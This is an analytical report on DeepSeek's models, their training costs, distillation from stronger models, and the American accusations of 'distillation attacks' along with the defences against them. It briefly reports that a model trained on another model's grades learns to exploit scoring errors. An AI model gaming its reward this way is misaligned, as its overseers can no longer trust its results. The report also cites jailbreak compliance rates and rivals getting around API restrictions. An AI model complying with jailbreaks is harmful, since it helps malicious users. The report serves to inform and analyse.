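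Epoch AI's other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited information about how it worked. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less computing power.

It is hard to tell how much o1's success helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek already had GRPO, and its V3 report from December 2024 describes training V3 on the reasoning of an early R1 model. So DeepSeek had a working reasoning model about three months after o1-preview came out. It may have reacted very quickly, or it may already have been working on the same idea, and o1's success only gave it the confidence to commit more chips.

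Even a follower that learned every detail on release day would have to train its own model. Epoch AI suggests this would take three months, during which the leader would also make progress. Leaders also learn from followers. By publishing R1's recipe, DeepSeek gave larger companies a free account of what had worked and what hadn't. For example, Guo and colleagues warn that if another model assigns the rewards, the model being trained learns to exploit errors in the scoring.

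### What the $5.6 million paid for

The best-known number about DeepSeek is the cost of training V3, $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

According to the V3 report, the total covers only the final run and excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which DeepSeek compared designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and the rent it includes is notional, because DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. He couldn't confirm the number, but if it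 is right, DeepSeek's total spending wasn't vastly different from that of an American AI company.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating the cost of even the final training run. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) checks the figure using the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3×10^24 operations. DeepSeek's chips would have had to run at about 23% of their theoretical maximum speed to finish in the reported time. That rate is mediocre, so the reported cost looks, if anything, high for that much computation.

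People misleadingly compared the cost of one DeepSeek training run with everything that American companies spend. Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, which would make V3 roughly four to nine times cheaper than a model it nearly matched. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, compared V3 with Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which had taken eleven times as many chip-hours and seemed weaker.

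DeepSeek later disclosed what it had spent on turning V3 into R1. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, R1-Zero cost $202,000, the training examples $10,000 and R1 itself $82,000, for a total of $294,000. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million. DeepSeek's figure again omits preparatory experiments, which it ran on a smaller model. Adding V3's final run brings the total to about $5.9 million.

OpenAI has published no such figure for o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10^24 operations and o1 took 4×10^25, but calls the o1 number a speculative guess. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute. If so, the tenfold difference comes almost entirely from the underlying models, V3 and GPT-4o, and has little to do with how efficiently either company taught its model to reason.

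### R1's price and the stock market

DeepSeek (2025) launched R1 on 20 January at $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek's V3 cost $1.10, compared with $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI attributes most of the price difference between R1 and o1 to profit margins, with OpenAI charging far more than its costs and DeepSeek barely more. If that is right, R1 was a much greater threat to OpenAI's profits than to its technical lead.

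The market reacted a week later, on Monday 27 January. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, their biggest drop since March 2020, erasing $589 billion of the company's value. The Edge Singapore reported that the previous record for any company was Nvidia's own loss of about $279 billion in September 2024. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq 100 nearly 3%.

The fall in Nvidia's share price is weak evidence about the value of being first, because Nvidia sells chips to leaders and followers alike. Investors seem to have feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. Amodei called the fall baffling. He argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend as much as before or more to get a better model, because better models are worth so much to them. Later spending supports his argument. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, American companies were building data centres on a larger scale than the Manhattan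 Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks.

### From R1-0528 to V4

DeepSeek kept releasing models quickly. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), it had published six models based on V3's design by the end of May 2025, including an update to V3 in March and an update to R1, called R1-0528, in May. It released V3.1 that summer.

CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against four American models and published the results in September. V3.1 was the best of the three, but the best American model beat it on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

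DeepSeek was much further behind on safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. The measurements are specific enough to take seriously, despite the patriotic tone of the press release, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates".

V3.2 came out in December 2025, four months after GPT-5, and performed about as well on reasoning benchmarks. A version that used more computing power reached gold-medal level at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model had less world knowledge than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a gap that DeepSeek attributes to less training compute. R1 had similarly trailed o1 on factual recall a year earlier. V3.2 also needed more tokens than Gemini 3 Pro to produce answers of the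 same quality and was worse at complex tasks.

DeepSeek released the first V4 models on 24 April 2026. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any token. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought it was the largest open-weight model yet. At its maximum text length of a million tokens, it needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. Gordon (2026) reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that DeepSeek had also become less dependent on Nvidia, since V4 came with full support from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

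Even so, CAISI rated V4 Pro only equal to GPT-5, which V3.2 had supposedly matched four months earlier. This is probably because V3.2 matched GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks, whereas CAISI's tests were broader. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task are about twelve times as high.

V4 Pro, priced at $3.48 per million output tokens, was still good value. It cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, a much smaller difference than the 27-fold gap in token price between R1 and o1.

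### Did R1 prove that leads don't last?

Many people took R1 as proof that a lead in AI is worth little, because a rival will soon offer the same thing for less. DeepSeek's record mostly supports this for any particular level of capability. R1 matched o1 on mathematics a month after o1's full release, and even on CAISI's stricter tests DeepSeek reached GPT-5's level in eight months. A company relying on sales of o1 at $60 per million tokens would soon have faced a cheaper rival. But OpenAI kept replacing its short leads with new ones. It had announced the stronger o3 a month before R1 came out, and it was still well ahead in April 2026.

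Amodei thought V3 fit the existing trend of falling costs. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the American models it resembled, and he judged it worse than them by the equivalent of about a factor of two in training cost. Together, these factors mean that V3 would have been on trend if it cost an eighth as much to train as those models. Amodei is a competitor of DeepSeek's and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play V3 down, and the factor of two is his own guess. However, he also predicted that American companies would soon achieve the same savings, and CAISI's September tests support that prediction.

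He explained R1 differently. The leading companies had only just begun to use reinforcement learning for reasoning, and were spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could therefore compete until the leaders scaled their spending to hundreds of millions. DeepSeek later disclosed that R1-Zero cost only $202,000, which fits his explanation well.

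If R1 was a one-off of this kind, followers should have fallen further behind as spending grew. On the ECI, the lag of the best open-weight models did grow, from about a month at R1's release to an average of four months in 2026. DeepSeek's eight-month lag on CAISI's tests also suggests that followers fell further behind, although CAISI measures the lag differently. But on the Artificial Analysis indexes, the lag has shrunk since R1. A new and still cheap method is therefore a good explanation for DeepSeek's brief parity with OpenAI, but it can't explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came close almost two years later, when reinforcement learning was no longer new or cheap.

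## How does training on a stronger model's outputs pass on its abilities?

DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning, then gave six smaller models much of the same ability by training them only on R1's written solutions. The best of them came within about seven percentage points of R1 in competition mathematics. A company can do the same with a rival's model, because it needs only the text that the rival sells by the token. Distillation is therefore an obvious possible explanation when a follower catches up quickly, but American officials and some people who train models disagree about how much of the catching up it explains.

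### Matching a teacher's probabilities

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) tried to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one that would be cheaper to run. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the large network the teacher and the small one the student.

An image-recognition network gives each possible label a probability. Ordinary training uses only the correct label, but the probabilities that a stronger model, the teacher, gives to the wrong labels are also informative. For a picture of a BMW, a good teacher might give "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. A student model that learns to reproduce those probabilities learns something about what cars look like that it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

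Unfortunately, a confident teacher gives wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect the student's training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore soften the probabilities with a temperature, T. If the teacher's logit for option i is z_i, its softened probability is

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

At T = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T brings them closer together. For a language model, the options are the possible next words. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the model knows only three words:

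| Next word | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mat | 6 | 87.9% | 54.7% |
| sofa | 4 | 11.9% | 33.1% |
| moon | 0 | 0.2% | 12.2% |

The student calculates its own probabilities, q_i, at the same temperature. Training then minimises a weighted average of two terms:

L = (1 − w) · T² · (−Σ p_i log q_i) + w · (−log c)

The first term is smallest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. In the second term, c is the probability the student assigns to the correct answer at T = 1. The weight w is usually small. The factor T² compensates for a high temperature, which reduces the first term's effect on the student's training by roughly the same factor.

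If an untrained student gives each word a probability of one third, the sum in the first term is 1.10. It would fall to 0.95 if the student matched the teacher. Training on this term raises the student's score for "mat", lowers it for "moon" and barely changes it for "sofa", because one third is already close to the teacher's probability. Training on the correct answer alone would lower the scores for "sofa" and "moon" equally, even though a sofa is a plausible place for a cat.

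Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The ordinary version had no protection against memorising its training examples, so the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against a digit it had never seen, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits, some of which look a bit like a 3.

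### Learning from text alone

An outsider can't do this with Claude or GPT, because their APIs don't provide the probabilities it requires. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what outsiders do. Outsiders see only the words the teacher outputs. In the example above, a customer would get "mat" about seven times in eight and would need about 460 tries, on average, to see "moon" once.

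The student therefore trains on the teacher's text much as it would on any other text. For an answer made up of tokens y_1 to y_n, the loss is

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

This is low when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote, considering everything that came before it. One token carries much less information than a full set of probabilities, but an answer can contain thousands of tokens. The whole process has four steps:

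1. The developer collects prompts, for example from past competitions and users' conversations, or has a model invent them.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the replies, often several for each prompt.
3. It filters the replies. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek kept only correct answers, and it threw out working that mixed languages or was hard to read.
4. It fine-tunes the student, which means continuing the training of an already pre-trained model on the saved text.

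A distillation project can start with only a few thousand answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because a team pays once for the answer to a difficult question and can then keep using it.

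Lambert writes that developers mostly use stronger models to clean up and refine data they already have. A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers or write plans for other programs to follow.

### R1's smaller copies

DeepSeek's own distillation experiment is unusually well documented because the company owned the teacher model and published its method. The students were existing models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained each one for two or three passes over 804,745 examples, which averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion. V3's pre-training used over 3,000 times as many tokens.

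Training the 32-billion-parameter student took about 2×10^21 operations, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly 1/2,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for R1, but it excludes the operations Alibaba had already used to pre-train the student.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
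| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

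The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but was well behind it on science questions and programming, so beating a rival on one kind of test doesn't show that a model is stronger overall. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse on AIME than a Qwen student less than half its size, which suggests that the student's pre-training matters as well as its size.

DeepSeek then tested whether a student could learn as much without a teacher. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning alone for over 10,000 steps, during which the model wrote about 5 million answers of its own. This model scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled version scored 72.6% and 57.2%. The distilled version also scored higher on the other two tests.

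The likely reason is that a small model rarely solves a hard problem, so reinforcement learning has little to reward, whereas R1's solution shows it every step. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models failed for a related reason. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. But reinforcement learning can work on a model this small. With it, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for its ordinary version.

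### From copied style to copied reasoning

Two years earlier, copying a stronger model had seemed unpromising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, including ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The results impressed the researchers at first. In blind comparisons, human raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

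But the imitation models did no better than their base models on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, and sometimes did worse. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, one imitation model produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. The raters, who weren't experts, could easily miss that kind of error.

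Gudibande and colleagues had much more success with a narrow goal. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of one factual test, and a model trained on these pairs came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. They concluded that using a better base model improved broad ability far more than adding more imitation data.

Base models have since improved a great deal, and DeepSeek trained its student models on almost thirty times as much text as the largest of these imitation datasets contained. The text also differed in content, because a chatbot's reply in 2023 typically gave a conclusion and perhaps a short explanation, while a reasoning model's output also includes its working, called a reasoning trace. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek's data averaged 6,094 tokens.

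*The Distillation Game* (2026) tests how much a student model gains from training on reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 3.4% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, after training on questions and final answers alone. With traces from small or mid-sized OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, it scored between 52% and 55%. Summaries of the traces also helped, though less, which matters for fast followers because OpenAI and Google hide the full traces from users.

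The same traces helped much less on MATH, a set of harder problems. The student scored 11% when trained on answers alone and between 12% and 16% when the training data included the working. Before this training, it had scored under 1% on GSM8K, which is low enough to suggest that it wasn't answering in the required form. Some of its large gain on those easier problems may therefore come from bringing out arithmetic that it had already learned.

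### What copying leaves out

A small student model can store less of its teacher's knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad range of abilities. It notes that OpenAI's "mini" models are often weak at recalling facts, and suspects that distilled models do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. If so, distillation could be one reason followers lag further behind on private tests than on public ones.

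A stronger teacher doesn't always help. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), most student models improved, but on some tasks at least one performed worse after distillation than before. Lambert reports similar surprises and considers choosing and mixing data from different teachers a research problem in itself. A follower with full access to Claude still has to work out which of its answers to train on.

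Gains are often confined to the skill in the training data. In *PassNet* (2026), for example, that skill is writing the parts of a compiler that make AI programs run faster. Training on a very small dataset of 3,899 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.139 to 0.371. This closed about 86% of the gap with frontier models, which scored about 0.410 on the same task. A follower would have to repeat this for a vast number of tasks to match Claude in everything.

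A follower also needs to run its own reinforcement learning, in which the student model learns from its own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because they don't show which of the student's habits lead to mistakes. Interconnects points out that generating the student's attempts takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning, so distillation can't avoid that computation. The follower also needs a wide variety of problems and reliable programs to check the answers.

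Distillation gives this process a head start, but R1-Zero was trained without one. A developer can also have its own model attempt each problem many times, then train it on the correct solutions. This wastes more computing power than distillation but doesn't require a rival's outputs.

A student that only matched its teacher's probabilities could at best equal the teacher, mistakes included. If the developer filters the teacher's answers, however, the student can learn from better answers than the teacher typically gives. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on a single attempt but 90% at least once in 64 attempts, and a developer can train the student on only the correct attempts. The claim in the newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's) that a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher is therefore too strong when answers are filtered.

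Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He attributes this largely to good distillation from versions of Opus. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that Chinese companies could pass the American frontier in a similar way. But distillation can't supply solutions to problems that no available teacher model can solve. DeepSeek concluded that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

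### How much of the catching up does it explain?

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined. Epoch considers three ways for developers with so much less compute to keep up: they could invent better methods than the leaders, reproduce the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models to improve their own. Any of these closes the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold difference unchanged.

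Epoch doubts that poorer developers can out-invent the leaders. Scarcity pushes them to be economical and to take risks on unusual ideas, but testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for cost of living.

Reproducing the leaders' methods helps followers avoid failed experiments, as it may have done for DeepSeek after OpenAI released o1, but leaders copy followers too. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to do research.

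Epoch finds training on the leaders' outputs the most convincing of the three explanations. It compares models trained on R1's outputs with ordinary models that reached the same scores through more pre-training. The distilled models needed several times less compute on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude less on MATH. Epoch warns that because the savings differ so much between the two benchmarks, neither number is a good guide to general ability.

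Epoch's evidence for a broad range of abilities is thinner. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini model does noticeably worse on some benchmarks. From this, Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed across a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be at a 2.5-to-1 disadvantage.

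Others rate the effect higher. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic lists disrupting "distillation attacks" among the measures that it says would preserve America's lead, and has said that copying gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the models that followers copy.

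Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* takes a position between these, and credits Chinese companies with excellent researchers and strong base models of their own. It describes post-training as an expensive process of discovery, and argues that a stronger teacher turns part of that discovery into cheaper learning. DeepSeek's experiment fits this account well, but it used small student models, so it provides little evidence of how much a Chinese company gains by training a frontier-sized model on Claude's answers.

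Lambert estimates that two of the companies Anthropic accuses of copying Claude took between 150 and 400 billion tokens from it, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's entire set of fine-tuning examples. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He considers it especially useful to companies with more money than chips, because buying answers through an API lets them rent someone else's computing power. Even so, he wouldn't call it a crucial factor, and he doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag. He still writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that stopping Chinese companies from hacking or jailbreaking American APIs is important for keeping the American lead.

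Followers have an alternative to distillation, which also limits how much of their progress it can explain. American companies pay specialist firms for worked solutions by human experts, and followers could do the same, though it would cost them more than distillation. Interconnected reports that China has no comparable industry yet, so independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot depend more on distillation than Alibaba or ByteDance, which have data from their other businesses. Losing access to American teacher models would probably be a temporary setback for the independents, according to Interconnected, since a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chip-making machines.

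Followers can also train on the outputs of each other's models. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers in place of Claude or GPT, and that they may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. Knowledge already passes in both directions between Chinese and Western developers. Sequoia Capital describes a Western developer that drew on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for its own model, Inkling.

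## Can leading companies stop rivals from training on their outputs?

Leading companies have so far made it slower and more expensive for rivals to train on their outputs, but they haven't stopped it. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences during 2026, and by November people familiar with two Chinese companies had told reporters that the new safeguards had slowed the companies' work. One of the two, Moonshot, had already started training on outputs from Google's and Meta's models instead.

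### The accusations

OpenAI complained first, days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected came from DeepSeek. A year later it took the complaint to US lawmakers. Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. OpenAI also alleged, according to Just Security, that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

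Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and says the three companies got access through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out a larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June, using almost 25,000 accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

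| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Disclosed | Main abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February 2026 | Agentic tasks, coding, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 | Agentic coding, using software tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | June 2026 | Agentic tasks, software engineering, long tasks |

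ThePrint reported that by September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers, including Xiaomi, of distilling its models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic now linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, though it may have already counted some of these in February.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a follower gained. DeepSeek's total was small, but Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade other answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Followers can also react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

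Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, partly because account data matched the companies' infrastructure and, in some cases, particular employees. But the counts are one company's allegations about its competitors, and nobody has independently verified them, as the think tank SCSP points out in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026).

The US government has gone further than the companies. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reported. They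 also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Nobody can currently test a claim as strong as "the core." *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a proper test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS still thinks the evidence is strong enough to act on, because competitive companies wouldn't go to so much trouble unless distillation helped them.

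Reuters's November 2026 investigation is useful because it relied on Chinese documents, not American companies' logs. It confirms that Chinese researchers trained models on OpenAI's answers, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts.

### Replies from China

DeepSeek has answered in the most detail. In their paper on R1, Guo and colleagues deny deliberately including OpenAI's output when pre-training V3, though they say some web pages they collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. They also told the paper's reviewers that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

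Other companies have mostly kept quiet. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to questions about the June letter, and Moonshot hadn't commented by late July, when the White House said it had evidence against the company. The Chinese embassy in Washington called those claims "entirely unfounded", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but in talks that month Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By September, OpenAI was saying that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning.

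The officials are right that distillation is standard. Anthropic itself calls it legitimate and widely used, and American companies routinely distil their own models. Western companies also build on Chinese models, as the developer of Inkling did with Kimi, and CNAS notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot to their cloud customers. However, Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude. The dispute is therefore about permission and deception, which Fortune (2026) described as a question of where to draw the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

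### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to hide the model's reasoning and show customers only the answer or a summary. This deprives rivals of some of the best training text, but the model may still write out an explanation when asked, and a rival's model can still learn something from summaries. Honest customers also lose out because they can't see where the reasoning behind a wrong answer failed.

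A company can also look for suspicious accounts, but individual accounts may look ordinary. By Anthropic's figures, the accounts linked to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. The company therefore has to look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which also inconveniences real students and founders.

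Developers can't see much of the traffic to their models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon receives the request and promises not to share inputs or outputs with the model's developer. CNAS adds that cloud companies have less reason to care about distillation, since they sell many developers' models and don't need any particular one to stay ahead. A follower can also spread its requests over several American companies, so that each sees only some of them. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify antitrust law so that competitors can share what they find, according to RANE's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of more distillation attacks* (2026).

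A third possibility is to alter the answers so that they make bad training data. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards that would do this without making Claude worse for legitimate customers, but it gave no results. This is difficult because customers and followers both want correct answers. If a developer spoiled one answer in five, a follower that could check them would throw out the bad ones and buy 25% more answers to replace them, while many ordinary customers could not filter them out. The developer could spoil only the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, but it would have to identify those accounts first.

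Contract terms give a company grounds to close accounts but do little to deter a user in another country who signed up under a false name. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but Anthropic wants Congress to declare "distillation attacks" illegal. A bill to identify and punish those responsible for them passed a House committee unanimously in April 2026. By July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was threatening sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Sanctions could also hurt the American businesses that host or build on those companies' models.

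Finally, a developer can limit who may use its strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports only one distillation case involving the company's Fable or Mythos-class models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because customers could use those models for only part of that period. A government can also restrict access. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration imposed sweeping restrictions on Anthropic's latest models, which lawmakers called a significant new use of export-control powers.

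### The price of withholding a model

A company has to sell access to its model to earn money from it, and every sale exposes the model's outputs. Rivals can buy these outputs cheaply. At $15 per million tokens, the output price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 150 to 400 billion tokens in Lambert's estimate would cost between $2.3 million and $6 million. Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 was running at over $7 million an hour, so it would lose almost nothing by refusing to sell to these rivals.

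Keeping a model from everyone is far more expensive. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth (an invented figure), holding it back for three months would cost about $1.6 billion. The company could still use the model for its own research, but some customers would leave for OpenAI or Google, which can match Claude without copying it. Withholding a model therefore protects a company's lead over distillers but lets closer rivals gain ground. Investors have noticed the problem too, and Osmonbekov (2026) asked in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* how defensible a lead like Anthropic's is.

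One company's defences also send followers to its competitors. Many Chinese developers turned to Gemini after OpenAI and Anthropic cracked down on distillation, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that Google's and Meta's latest releases had made them attractive substitutes. If distilling Gemini works nearly as well, Anthropic bears the whole expense of protecting Claude and gains only a little time. The defences would work better if every leading company adopted them, although followers could still learn from the best open-weight models.

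### Did the crackdown lengthen the lag?

The most direct evidence comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but was behind schedule, and one person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. A new US rule on overseas computing took effect only on 19 November, so it probably explains little of the delay, which had already happened. But the source is anonymous, and projects as ambitious as GLM-5.5 often run late anyway. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the one Z.ai released in its place.

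The new rule targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s. DeepSeek used 2,048 similar chips to train V3 in 2024.

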